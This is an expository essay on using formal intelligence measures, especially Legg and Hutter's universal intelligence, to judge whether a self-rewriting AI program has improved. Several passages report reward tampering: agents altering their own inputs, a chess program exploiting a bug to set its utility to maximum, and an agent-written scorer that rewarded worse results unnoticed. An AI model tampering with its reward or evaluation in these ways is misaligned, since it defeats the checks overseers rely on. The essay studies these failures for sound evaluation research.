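# Formal intelligence measures as yardsticks for whether a program has improved itself

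## What a yardstick for self-improvement has to do

A self-improving program changes its own code, or the prompts and tools it works through, in order to perform better. Most recent ones run on large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Every change raises the question of whether the new version (B) is better than the old one (A). Any answer depends on some measure, even if nobody has written it down.

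*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that routinely decides whether to keep changes to itself. The agent may rewrite its prompts, its tools, its stored advice and even the procedure by which it proposes rewrites. A language model looks for weaknesses in the records of recent runs, then proposes one edit to at most twelve files and predicts what the edit will fix. The kernel, a separate program that the agent cannot write to, runs the edited version on two sets of tasks and scores it between 0 and 1. It accepts the edit only if neither score falls by more than 0.03, a margin for noise, and the cost is at most one and a half times the old cost. Edits that gain more than 0.3 go to a human for review, presumably because such a large jump looks more like a scoring fault than progress. The one time the agent tried to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, the kernel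 rejected the edit because it cost too much.

Any fault in the score is also a fault in such a gate. In three other runs, Ganesan let agents choose a research problem and write the scoring program for it. One of the scoring programs gave worse results higher scores, and none of the system's checks caught the mistake.

Other designs judge rewrites differently. The Gödel machine, a theoretical proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, accepts a rewrite of itself only after a proof that the rewrite raises expected utility. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a working system, relies on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) recounts that the system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on part of SWE-bench, a collection of software-repair problems, and that the research agent AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. An agent that modifies itself without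 a score still needs one to show that it has improved. The agent in *SelfSearch* (2026) modifies itself without any reward, but the evidence for its success is that the modified agents beat the original on average in all six pairings of model and benchmark.

### Why "better" needs a measure, and the same one at every step

Even when the facts about two programs are not in dispute, which one is better can depend on whether the short, medium or long term matters. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) gives an example. In each round of a game, a player chooses 0 or 1 and receives that many points. One program always chooses at random and averages half a point per round. Another chooses 0 for the first 100 rounds, then 1 until round 5,000, and then chooses at random. After 100 rounds the first program leads by about 50 points to none, but after 5,000 it trails by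 about 2,500 to 4,900. Over an unlimited run, their averages converge.

A measure must do more to support a claim of recursive self-improvement, because the claim concerns a chain of versions. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdoes people at every such activity could design still better machines, and Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace present work on recursive self-improvement back to that remark. They write the chain as a sequence of programs S₀, S₁, S₂, ..., in which each program improves on its predecessor as measured by a given utility function.

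The utility function has to stay the same from one comparison to the next. Suppose a coding test ranks B above A, and a writing test ranks A above B. A program that changes from A to B based on the coding test, then back to A based on the writing test, has recorded two improvements but is the same program it was at the start. A single numerical measure rules this out because if B scores above A and C scores above B, then C scores above A.

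In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. They hold that a claim of accumulating gains needs a score for every retained round on one fixed set of tasks. They call a step that alters the evaluator or the definition of success a "criterion change". Fixed tasks matter because a loop can drift towards whatever its own judge scores highly. In one study they cite, a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's outputs while hidden exact-match accuracy did not change.

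According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), reported comparisons across rounds are rarer than reports of single-round gains. The experiments in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) test for several improvements within one run and give every version the same evaluation budget, so that a gain reflects a better algorithm and not more computing. Even if a score rises from round to round, further improvement may not have become any easier. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes this distinction central to the word "recursive".

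### Four demands

A measure used to settle whether a program has improved itself should be general, independent of arbitrary choices, computable, and sensitive to small gains. This list adapts some of the properties that Legg and Hutter want from any measure of machine intelligence (*Universal Intelligence*, 2007).

Generality matters because a program can improve at one task by getting worse at everything else. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is the standard example. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would remain a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. A program that rewrote itself into Deep Blue would score very well on a chess test, even if it had lost its other abilities. How general the measure must be depends on the claim. A chess test is enough to show that a program has become better at chess, but the claim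 that it has become more capable covers far more than any one test can measure.

A yardstick is hard to make independent of arbitrary choices. Legg and Hutter observe that intelligence tests for people differ in how much weight they give to logical puzzles, language and visual reasoning, and that these weights reflect the culture and theories of the people who set them. If version A of a program is better at puzzles and version B is better at reading, the weights decide which version scores higher. The same is true of any task distribution, meaning a stated set of tasks with stated weights. Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's own measure, takes its weights from a theory of computation instead, but someone still has to choose the computer on which program lengths are measured.

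Computability means that somebody can actually obtain the number. Legg and Hutter separate the definition of a quantity from a test for it, and so accept an uncomputable definition of intelligence. They compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no significant regularity, but a statistician can check for only some regularities. A person who must accept or reject a code change next week also needs a test. Zhang and colleagues state a proof that improvement is undecidable in general, which means that no single procedure returns the right verdict on every possible change, though sound verdicts on particular changes remain possible.

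A yardstick for self-improvement has to detect small gains, because a program may improve by many small steps that a coarse measure would miss. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, yields only a pass or a fail. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) complained that it therefore offered little guidance to researchers whose programs were nowhere near passing. If two programs both fail, the test doesn't show which is better. They contrast it with a proposal to score programs by how tightly they compress English text. The best compressors of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character and people about 1, so the score can show small gains between those figures.

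Graded scores are also noisy. If a program solves half of all tasks of some kind, its score on a random sample of sixty will typically be off by about six and a half percentage points through chance alone, so a real gain of two points is hard to detect. Testing on more tasks would reveal the gain but take more resources. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes this trade-off, noting that full benchmark runs are reliable but resource-intensive, while small subsets need fewer resources but are much noisier. The margin in Ganesan's gate allows an edit that lowers the score by 0.02. If the kernel compares each edit only with the version it would replace, ten such edits in a row would all be accepted and lower the score by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

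### Agents, environments and value

Legg and Hutter developed universal intelligence between 2005 and 2007, first in a poster, then in the 2006 report and the long paper of December 2007. It grew out of an ordering of agents in Hutter's earlier theory of AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. They aimed to define machine intelligence, not to assess self-rewriting programs. But the long paper closes with a call by the researcher W. L. Johnson for a measure that would let people judge one program more or less intelligent than another, as in comparing A with B, and so tell whether the field was making progress.

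Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person. An environment receives those actions and returns observations and rewards.

Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A player who guesses right keeps both coins, and otherwise gets nothing. The player is the agent and the guesses are its actions. The coins, and whoever tosses them and pays out, form the environment. The observation is the number of heads, and the reward is one dollar or zero. Reward takes the place of instructions, because one cannot explain a goal to a dog or to an arbitrary program. One can instead reward some behaviour and not the rest,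 and the goal is then to collect as much reward as possible.

A policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. "Always guess one head" is a policy. With fair coins it is the best one, because one head comes up half the time. It earns 50 cents a round on average, against 25 cents for always guessing 0 or always guessing 2. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time and one head only 18%. A policy that counts heads and adapts will switch to guessing 2, while the fixed policy will keep earning an average of 18 cents a round. Universal intelligence depends only on a program's policy, so a rewrite that makes the program run twice as fast without changing any of its actions doesn't change its score.

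The value of a policy in an environment is the total reward that the policy can expect to earn there. In a game without end the total may be infinite, so a common remedy is to discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each round:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^{2} r_3 + \cdots\,\right].$$

Here π is the policy, μ the environment, $r_i$ the reward in round i, and **E** the average over all random outcomes. Multiplying by 1 − γ keeps the result between 0 and 1 when each reward is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away.

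The choice of discount factor can change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 in every round after that. At round 100 the steady policy leads 90 to 36. At round 1,000 the explorer leads 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want a free parameter inside a definition of intelligence, so they dropped γ and admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment then determines how much early reward counts relative to late reward.

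### Program length and Occam's razor

There are infinitely many environments, so giving each the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Some must therefore count more than others, and Legg and Hutter weight environments by their simplicity. To measure simplicity they need a universal computer, which can run any program, including one that imitates any other computer, as a laptop can imitate an old games console. The universal computer chosen for this is called the reference machine. Its programs are strings of bits, so every program has a length.

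The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine:

$$K(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\,l(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x\,\},$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the machine, p a program and l(p) its length in bits. A string of a trillion zeros is very long and has a very low complexity, since a short loop that prints 0 a trillion times will produce it. For an irregular string of a trillion random bits there is usually nothing better than a program that contains the string. Counting shows why. Short programs are scarce: fewer than one string in five hundred, at any given length, has a program that is ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. The drawback is that no algorithm can work out K for every string.

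Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everybody answers 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. People reject it because it is needlessly complicated, and examiners mark 10 as correct. To build the same preference into a score, Legg and Hutter halve the weight of an environment for each extra bit in its shortest description, which gives it the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. An environment with a 10-bit shortest description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets less than one millionth.

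An environment can be complex in this sense and still be easy, for example if it gives full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because an agent that does not yet know its environment has to guess which description is true, and they want agents that try simple descriptions first to score higher on average. The universal intelligence of a policy is the sum of its values over all computable environments, each multiplied by the environment's weight.

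## Deciding which two things to compare

Universal intelligence scores a policy, which specifies how a program acts over its whole lifetime. Because the policy covers the millionth round as well as the first, it already includes whatever the program will learn in between.

The policy also includes any changes the program will make to its own code. Suppose a program plays the Two Coins Game with coins that land heads nine times in ten. It starts with the rule "guess one head". After 100 rounds it looks up which result came up most often, almost certainly two heads, and rewrites its rule to "guess two heads". The starting code and the history together determine the code in every later round, and therefore every guess. So although a reader of the code would see two programs, A and B, there is only one policy: guess one head for 100 rounds, then guess whichever number came up most often in those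 rounds. Over 1,000 rounds it earns about 747 dollars, 18 from the first 100 rounds and 729 from the rest. That total doesn't separately show the improvement from 18 to 81 cents a round. A program that never changed its code, but kept a tally and switched its guess at the same moment, would have the same policy and the same score.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about Q-learning and SARSA, two standard algorithms that adjust their behaviour as rewards come in. Each follows a single policy throughout, even though its rule for acting in a given situation keeps changing.

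This assumes that only the program's own code and observations can change it. If an engineer replaces the code, the starting code and the history no longer determine what the program will do, so A and B are two policies with two scores. If the program rewrites itself, the evaluator has to divide the program's lifetime at the rewrite and decide how to score each part.

### Restart, keep the memory, or score the rest of the life

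One option is to restart both versions. The tester copies the code of A and B, gives each copy an empty history, and runs both from the first round in every environment. The scores measure how well the code performs when the program hasn't yet learned anything about its environment. In the coin example, B beats A by 81 cents to 18 if the test uses the same biased coins, but loses by 25 cents to 50 with fair coins. The rewrite hard-coded a fact about one pair of coins, which lowers B's score with most other pairs.

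Another option is to let each version keep its memory when it moves into the test environments. The scores then measure what the program can do now, including with the knowledge it has stored. That knowledge can lower the scores. Suppose a program always guesses the most frequent result in its tally, and the tally holds 200 rounds with the biased coins, including about 162 double heads and 36 single heads. Moved to fair coins, the program keeps guessing two heads until the single heads catch up, which takes about 500 rounds. With an empty tally, the same code would usually settle on the right guess much sooner.

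More often memory helps, and then it's hard to tell what caused the gain. B has run longer than A, so a higher score may come entirely from the extra experience. When A's code can read B's memory, the tester can also run the two together. If that combination scores as well as B, the rewrite contributed nothing to the gain. The tester must also decide in advance what counts as memory. The agent in Ganesan's *Infinity Machine* can edit its own stored advice, which one tester might wipe as memory and another might keep as part of the program.

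The remaining option is to leave the program where it is and score the rest of its life. The tester takes the history h up to the rewrite, and compares the reward to expect from there on if A continues with the reward to expect if B takes over. Nobody knows which environment the program is in, so the comparison averages over all of them:

$$\sum_{\mu} w_{\mu}(h)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h), \qquad w_{\mu}(h) \propto 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(h).$$

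Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)$ is the reward that policy π can still expect in environment μ after history h, and μ(h) is the probability that μ would have produced the observations and rewards in h, given the actions. An environment counts for more the simpler it is and the better it fits h. Legg and Hutter describe their ideal agent, AIXI, as weighing environments this way when it chooses an action. In the coin game B now wins easily, because a hundred rounds with about 81 double heads make fair coins very unlikely. So the rewrite is an excellent move for the program in its actual situation, but it may still make the code worse in general.

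Both versions must start from the same history. Because no environment gives more than 1 in total reward, the reward still to come shrinks with time. One of Legg and Hutter's examples gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in round k whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. After ten rounds, even a perfect agent can collect at most 1/1,024 more. Comparing A's expected future reward at the start with B's ten rounds later would make almost any rewrite look far worse than the original.

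Whether to restart both versions of a program before comparing them depends on the claim. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but makes mistakes that an adult knows to avoid, is as intelligent as the adult. They treat this as a question of time scale. In their view, dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while dealing with it eventually may take very little intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions may be enough. They therefore identify intelligence with learning and adapting as quickly as the problem allows. On that view, someone who claims that a program has made itself more intelligent should restart both versions, and someone who claims that it has become more capable can let them keep what they know. The psychologist Raymond Cattell made a similar distinction in people between fluid intelligence, a general ability to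 deal with new problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up.

If a tester runs through environments in order from the shortest program to the longest, the agent could learn the order and exploit it, so Legg and Hutter require the tester to return the agent to its initial state before each environment. They don't require this reset for every test, but it's a good habit when comparing versions, because otherwise a version may improve by practising on the test. The reset doesn't require an empty memory, since the tester can save each version with its memory and restore that copy before every environment.

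The length of the test matters too. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduces AIQ, a practical estimate of universal intelligence that runs agents in randomly sampled environments. The most sophisticated agent tested, MC-AIXI, ranked first when each run lasted 100,000 rounds, but it learned slowly and ranked lower in shorter runs. A rewrite that turns a quick, simple learner into a slow, powerful one will therefore look like a loss in short runs and a gain in long ones.

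### Rewrites that only save time

A rewrite that only makes a program faster does not raise its universal intelligence, and Legg and Hutter chose this deliberately. They argue that a resource limit in the definition is superfluous if physics already imposes one and wrong if it doesn't, since a new and vastly more powerful kind of computer would not make the machines running on it any less intelligent. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not count as more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Only speed of learning counts, because a program that needs fewer rounds to find out which actions are rewarded will collect more reward.

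I think few readers would accept this for self-improvement.

Faster code is one of the most obvious gains a program can make by rewriting itself, and Everitt and colleagues give it as their example of a self-modification that may be beneficial.

A time limit can make the score reflect a gain in speed, because speed then affects which moves the program makes. Suppose a test allows a fixed time for each move and records a default move when the time runs out. A needs 20 seconds a move and B needs 2. With a limit of 5 seconds, B makes its own moves and A gets the default. With a limit of 30 seconds both finish, and with a limit of 1 second neither does, so in both cases the scores are equal despite B's greater speed.

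A program that can use spare time will benefit from a speedup under a wider range of time limits. MC-AIXI plans by simulating possible futures, and Legg and Veness found that its score rose consistently as they allowed it more simulations per round. If a rewrite made each simulation ten times faster, and the test allowed a fixed number of seconds per round, the program could run ten times as many. The speedup would not raise its score on AIQ as they built it, because their time limit of 1,000 computation steps per round applied to the environment programs and not to the agent.

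The better system under one time limit may not be the better one under another. *From Grind to Grasp* therefore compares systems across all budgets of work, with the outside information held fixed, and calls the resulting profile a system's "grasp". B's grasp dominates A's if B can reach every level of performance that A can, with no more work than A needs. Often neither dominates. For example, one chess engine may play better with little computation, while another may benefit more from a large budget. In that case, one system can be called better only for a given budget.

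### Agents inside their own environment

The theory behind universal intelligence places the agent outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say AIXI is based on the assumption that its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but isn't part of the game. A real program runs on a computer inside the world, where its own actions, other programs and accidents can change its code.

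According to Everitt and colleagues, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011) lets some of an agent's actions change the program it will run in future. In Ring and Orseau's companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the environment can read and write the agent's code, and the agent can alter its own inputs. The ability to alter inputs undermined the goals of three of the paper's four kinds of agent, including the kind that maximises reward. A comparison of two versions is therefore fair only if the program cannot reach the reward signal. Otherwise B may score higher than A only because it has learned to tamper with the score.

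*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposed a measure a year later. It first lets the agent share storage with its environment, then has the environment carry out all of the agent's computation. The environment can modify the agent, and the environment's limits on time and space also apply to the agent. Thinking therefore takes time in the same environment that gives the rewards, so a rewrite that only makes the program faster can raise its score. Wyeth and Hutter object that in the most extreme version the agent is just a collection of bits in the environment's memory. They grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

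Everitt and colleagues stay closer to the standard model of an agent and treat rewriting as part of its actions. Each action affects the world and specifies the policy that will choose the next action. They measure an agent's performance by the utility it can expect over its whole life, including the effects of every rewrite, as judged by its original utility function. This again gives one number for a whole life, but the model also lets them work out which rewrites an agent would make.

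Whether an agent can safely rewrite itself depends on how it evaluates its future. If it uses whatever utility function it will have at the time, its best move is to adopt one that assigns maximum utility to everything. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to the maximum, so it no longer needs to win. If the agent instead overlooks that a rewrite will change its later choices, it is indifferent between rewrites and may damage itself by accident. Only an agent that foresees those changes and judges them by its present utility function is safe. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent's initial policy is optimal by that standard, every policy it later adopts will act equally well in the situations that actually arise. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent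 that requires a strict gain before each rewrite will never rewrite itself.

A tester should therefore judge B by the standard set before the rewrite and by how B actually behaves afterwards. The theorem starts from an agent that is already optimal, so the agent cannot raise its performance by changing its policy. Real programs can improve because they start far from optimal, and a major reason for that is limited computing power, which the model leaves out.

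Wyeth and Hutter find the same gap. They study "joint AIXI", a variant that predicts its own actions and the environment's responses with one universal prior, as though both came from a single source. Even in an environment that returns each action as the reward, some sequences of actions keep the predictor from ever learning the pattern, though nobody knows whether joint AIXI would produce these worst-case sequences itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the variant was meant to illustrate failures, not to solve them. Wyeth and Hutter think better of reflective AIXI, which can reason about environments containing agents as powerful as itself. But it still assumes unlimited computing, and they regard its treatment of recursive self-improvement as an open question. None of these models yet gives a tester a number to use in place of the comparisons above.

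### What to hold equal

In any comparison, a difference in conditions can be mistaken for a difference between versions of the program. *From Grind to Grasp* distinguishes three sources of better performance in language models: more computation on the task, a change to the trained model, and access to the products of earlier work.

The original program, A, and the changed program, B, need the same computing budget, both per action and in total, on the same hardware. If B may make ten attempts at each problem and A only one, B's higher score may come only from the extra attempts. The computing used to produce B should be recorded separately, because it matters when the claim is that the program has become better at making improvements.

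The two versions also need the same data, unless the claim is about what B has learned. Neither version should have seen the test tasks. Notes and saved results can carry answers from one run into the next, so the tester has to check the memory as well as the training data. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) adds that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it. A tester who lets versions keep their memories should check that nothing except the versions themselves has edited those memories.

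A and B may have different tools. A chess program with a table of endgames solved in advance has far less to work out during a game. If people installed the table between the two tests, A should have it too. If the program built the table itself, the table is part of the improvement and only B should have it, though the work of building it still counts against B. The same goes for the harness, the software that runs a program on a test, since a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged program.

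Outside help includes hints, corrections, human review, and a newer underlying language model if its supplier released one between the tests. A version that receives a hint or an intermediate result is solving an easier problem, because it has less work left to do.

Whether help comes from outside the system depends on where the tester draws the system's boundary. *From Grind to Grasp* describes a language model inside a controller, a program that writes prompts, checks the answers and decides whether to try again. If the controller writes a better prompt, that is the system's own achievement when the system is the whole workflow, but it is outside help when the system is the model alone, and the model hasn't improved. The tester has to draw the boundary in the same place for A and B.

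## Scoring a program by universal intelligence

After settling which two policies to compare, a tester can give each of them a score with Legg and Hutter's formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here π is the policy and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the value of the policy in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on the reference machine.

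Υ is the reward a program can expect in an environment drawn at random, where each environment μ has probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$ of being drawn and the program is given no information about which one it is in. The probabilities add up to less than 1, so sometimes no environment is drawn and the program earns nothing. Υ therefore always lies between 0 and 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same idea to write the score as the value of a policy in a single mixture of all the environments.

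### Why these environments, and why these weights

Legg and Hutter wanted E to be as large as possible. The largest candidate is the set of all probability rules by which an environment could respond to actions, but there are more such rules than finite descriptions. Some therefore have no program, so no computer could run a test in them, and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. Restricting E to computable environments removes these and still leaves infinitely many, with no upper limit on their complexity. Computable environments can still be random. A program can't print the results of a particular long series of coin tosses unless it contains them, but it can easily compute the rule "heads with probability one half". The Two Coins Game would therefore belong to E if its prizes shrank from round to round so that their total never exceeded 1.

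One objection is that the physical universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that no known law of physics is uncomputable. They add that even if physicists found one, a computable approximation would still be accurate in a huge range of situations.

The limit on total reward replaces the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.95, an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess. Legg and Hutter considered a discount of $1/i^2$ in round i, which makes an agent plan further ahead as it gets older, but they preferred the simpler rule that total reward in any environment cannot exceed 1. The rule is natural for a game but odd for the real world, where rewards have no such limit. They reply that reward is an interpretation of what happens in the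 world, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system to do the interpreting. They build the goal system into the environment for convenience.

The weights are harder to justify. Equal weights are impossible for an infinite set, and even for a finite one they can make the measure useless for comparing programs. The "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready states, roughly, that if every possible problem counts equally, all search methods do equally well on average. Bruce Edmonds concluded from this that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter point out that the theorem doesn't apply, because their weights are unequal.

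Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they want to reward agents for guessing sensibly, even though a sensible guess can fail. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" Players get each note they say yes to. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. But the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A dim player who has noticed no pattern may say no and live. Legg and Hutter still call yes the more intelligent answer, so their measure has to reward good guesses on average over many environments.

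Universal intelligence weights environments by complexity rather than difficulty because the agent has to guess an environment's rules, and Occam's razor applies to its guesses. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. Weighting by difficulty would make an environment with intricate rules count as much as the simplest one if it gave full reward for any action.

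*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in the mathematical definition. This disagreement matters in practice because the weights can determine which of two versions of a program scores higher.

### Scoring versions A and B

Suppose a program rewrites itself, turning version A into version B, and consider two environments, X and Y. A earns 0.8 in X and 0.2 in Y. B earns 0.6 in X and 0.9 in Y. The shortest program for X is 2 bits long and the shortest for Y is 5 bits long. (Real environments would need longer programs, but small numbers are easier to follow.)

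| Environment | Weight | A's value | A's value × weight | B's value | B's value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.6 | 0.150 |
| Y | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.9 | 0.028 |
| Total | | | 0.206 | | 0.178 |

The verdict is that B is worse than A.

A scores higher than B, even though A's unweighted average over the two environments is 0.5 and B's is 0.75. B gains 0.7 in Y and loses only 0.2 in X, but X has eight times the weight of Y, so the gain in Y is worth only about 0.09 in X. B would score higher only if Y had more than two sevenths the weight of X, which requires the shortest program for Y to be at most one bit longer than the shortest for X. Program lengths depend on the reference machine, so a different machine can reverse the ranking.

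The totals also leave out every other environment. X and Y together have about 28% of the weight, and A leads by less than 0.03, so a modest advantage for B elsewhere would put B ahead. The rest of this example assumes that A and B earn the same in all other environments, so A still scores higher.

Someone who runs the program only in Y should install B, but universal intelligence doesn't take into account where anyone intends to use a program.

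### A ladder of agents

Legg and Hutter illustrate the measure with a series of simple agents, each a little more capable than the last. These agents can stand for successive versions of one program that rewrites itself three times.

The original program acts at random. It gets some reward, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. Legg and Hutter expect it to have the lowest score of any agent that isn't trying to do badly.

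The first rewrite adds a table to produce what Legg and Hutter call the basic agent. The table records the average reward that followed each action after each observation. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated next reward 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. They argue that almost every environment, simple or complex, has some structure that such a table will capture, so the basic agent should score above the random one. It should also score above Deep Blue, which can play chess but fails to exploit trivial patterns anywhere else.

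The second rewrite lengthens the memory, so that the two-back agent keeps statistics for each combination of the last two actions, observations and rewards. This helps in the environment that rewards an agent only for changing its action. The agent has two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe. The best policy is to alternate, and the two-back agent can discover this because its table includes its previous action.

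In an environment that rewards only a change of action, the basic agent can't learn to alternate, and it may do worse than the random agent. Suppose its estimates start at zero and it breaks ties at random. When it first earns a reward, say for down, down looks like the better action. It then plays down again with a probability of 95%, but repeating an action earns nothing. The random agent changes its action half the time, so it collects half the available reward on average. The first rewrite, from the random agent to the basic one, therefore made the program worse in this environment, even if it was an improvement overall.

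The third rewrite adds planning. In the slide environment, an agent at the bottom of a slide can rest, for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ in round k, or climb, for no reward. An agent at the top slides down in the next round whatever it does, for a reward of $2^{-k}$. The two-back agent compares the small reward for resting with zero and stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb. The two-forward agent adds up its estimated rewards for the next two rounds and gets a higher total for climbing. Always resting gives a total reward of 1/16, while climbing at every opportunity gives 1/3, more than five times as much.

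Legg and Hutter argue for these orderings informally but do not prove them. They reason that each agent generalises the one before it, so it can adapt to every pattern that its predecessor could. This ignores the time an agent needs to learn. Suppose there are two actions, two observations and two possible rewards. The basic agent needs two rows in its table, one for each observation, and the two-back agent needs 64, one for each way the last two rounds can have gone. Filling 64 rows takes much longer. Since an environment's total reward cannot exceed 1, there may be little reward left by the time the two-back agent has learned. In an environment where only the latest observation matters, its total reward might never catch up with the basic agent's.

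Legg and Hutter claim only that the orderings hold "in general", and they concede that with more complex agents it is usually difficult to show by theory which one scores higher. Most real rewrites involve such agents, so a tester will have to estimate their scores by experiment.

### How much a gain counts

A gain in one environment cannot raise Υ by more than that environment's weight. If the shortest program for the slide environment had 20 bits, the improvement from 1/16 to 1/3 would add about a quarter of a millionth to Υ. The third rewrite adds more than that because the ability to plan two rounds ahead helps in many other environments too. But a rewrite that helps only with one complicated task barely changes Υ. To raise Υ by 0.001 through 30-bit environments alone, a program would have to go from total failure to perfection in about a million of them.

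Universal intelligence gives simple environments more weight. A program that already does well in them can improve only in complex environments, where the weights are tiny. Over a chain of rewrites, its later gains will therefore look smaller than its early ones, even if people would value them more.

*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises the very high weight that the universal prior gives to the simplest problems. It adds that a very intelligent being might do worse than less intelligent ones on some problems, so ability need not rise steadily with complexity. Version B would be an example, since it does much better than A in the complex environment but a little worse in the simple one, and Υ ranks it below A.

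According to *AI Evaluation* (2014), most environments don't separate agents at all, because every agent earns the same reward or gets stuck after a few steps. Such environments add the same amount to both scores, so the difference between A and B stays the same, but the percentage difference changes and doesn't measure how much better A is. On X and Y alone, A's score is about 16% higher than B's. If other environments add 0.5 to each, the scores become 0.706 and 0.678, and A's is only about 4% higher.

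Even differences in score are hard to interpret. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that puts 99.9% of the weight on a single environment, in which the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. Under this prior, no policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999. A rewrite that changed only the program's first move could take it from one end of the scale to the other.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, acknowledge in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. They say that restricting the set of environments would require strong additional assumptions. They use the score to picture a continuum from human-level systems through superintelligent ones to a theoretical endpoint, AIXI, rather than as a literal measure.

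### The ceiling

The highest possible Υ belongs to AIXI, which weighs the environments, works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. So Legg and Hutter can write the upper bound of the scale as

$$\bar{\Upsilon} = \max_{\pi} \Upsilon(\pi) = \Upsilon(\pi^{\text{AIXI}}).$$

The upper bound is below 1 because one environment in E gives no reward, whatever the agent does. Another gives every agent full reward, so every score is above 0. Leike and Hutter observe that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high. An agent that reliably earns the least possible reward needs to understand its environment as well as one that earns the most. So if a rewrite pushed a program's score far below that of random behaviour, the program might have great ability but be using it to lower its reward.

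AIXI has the highest average score, but it need not be the best in every environment. A program built for chess will beat AIXI in their first games, because AIXI has to find out that it is playing chess. According to Genewein and colleagues, a specialised system may also do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it only once the set of tasks is broad enough. They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training procedure. A comparison with a trained model requires giving AIXI the same training data first. Someone testing versions A and B must likewise choose whether to restart them or let them keep what they have learned.

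No program can reach the maximum score, because AIXI is uncomputable, but programs can come arbitrarily close to it. Leike and Hutter prove more generally that the scores of computable policies are dense among the scores of all policies, meaning that for every policy and every ε > 0, some computable policy scores within ε of that policy's score.

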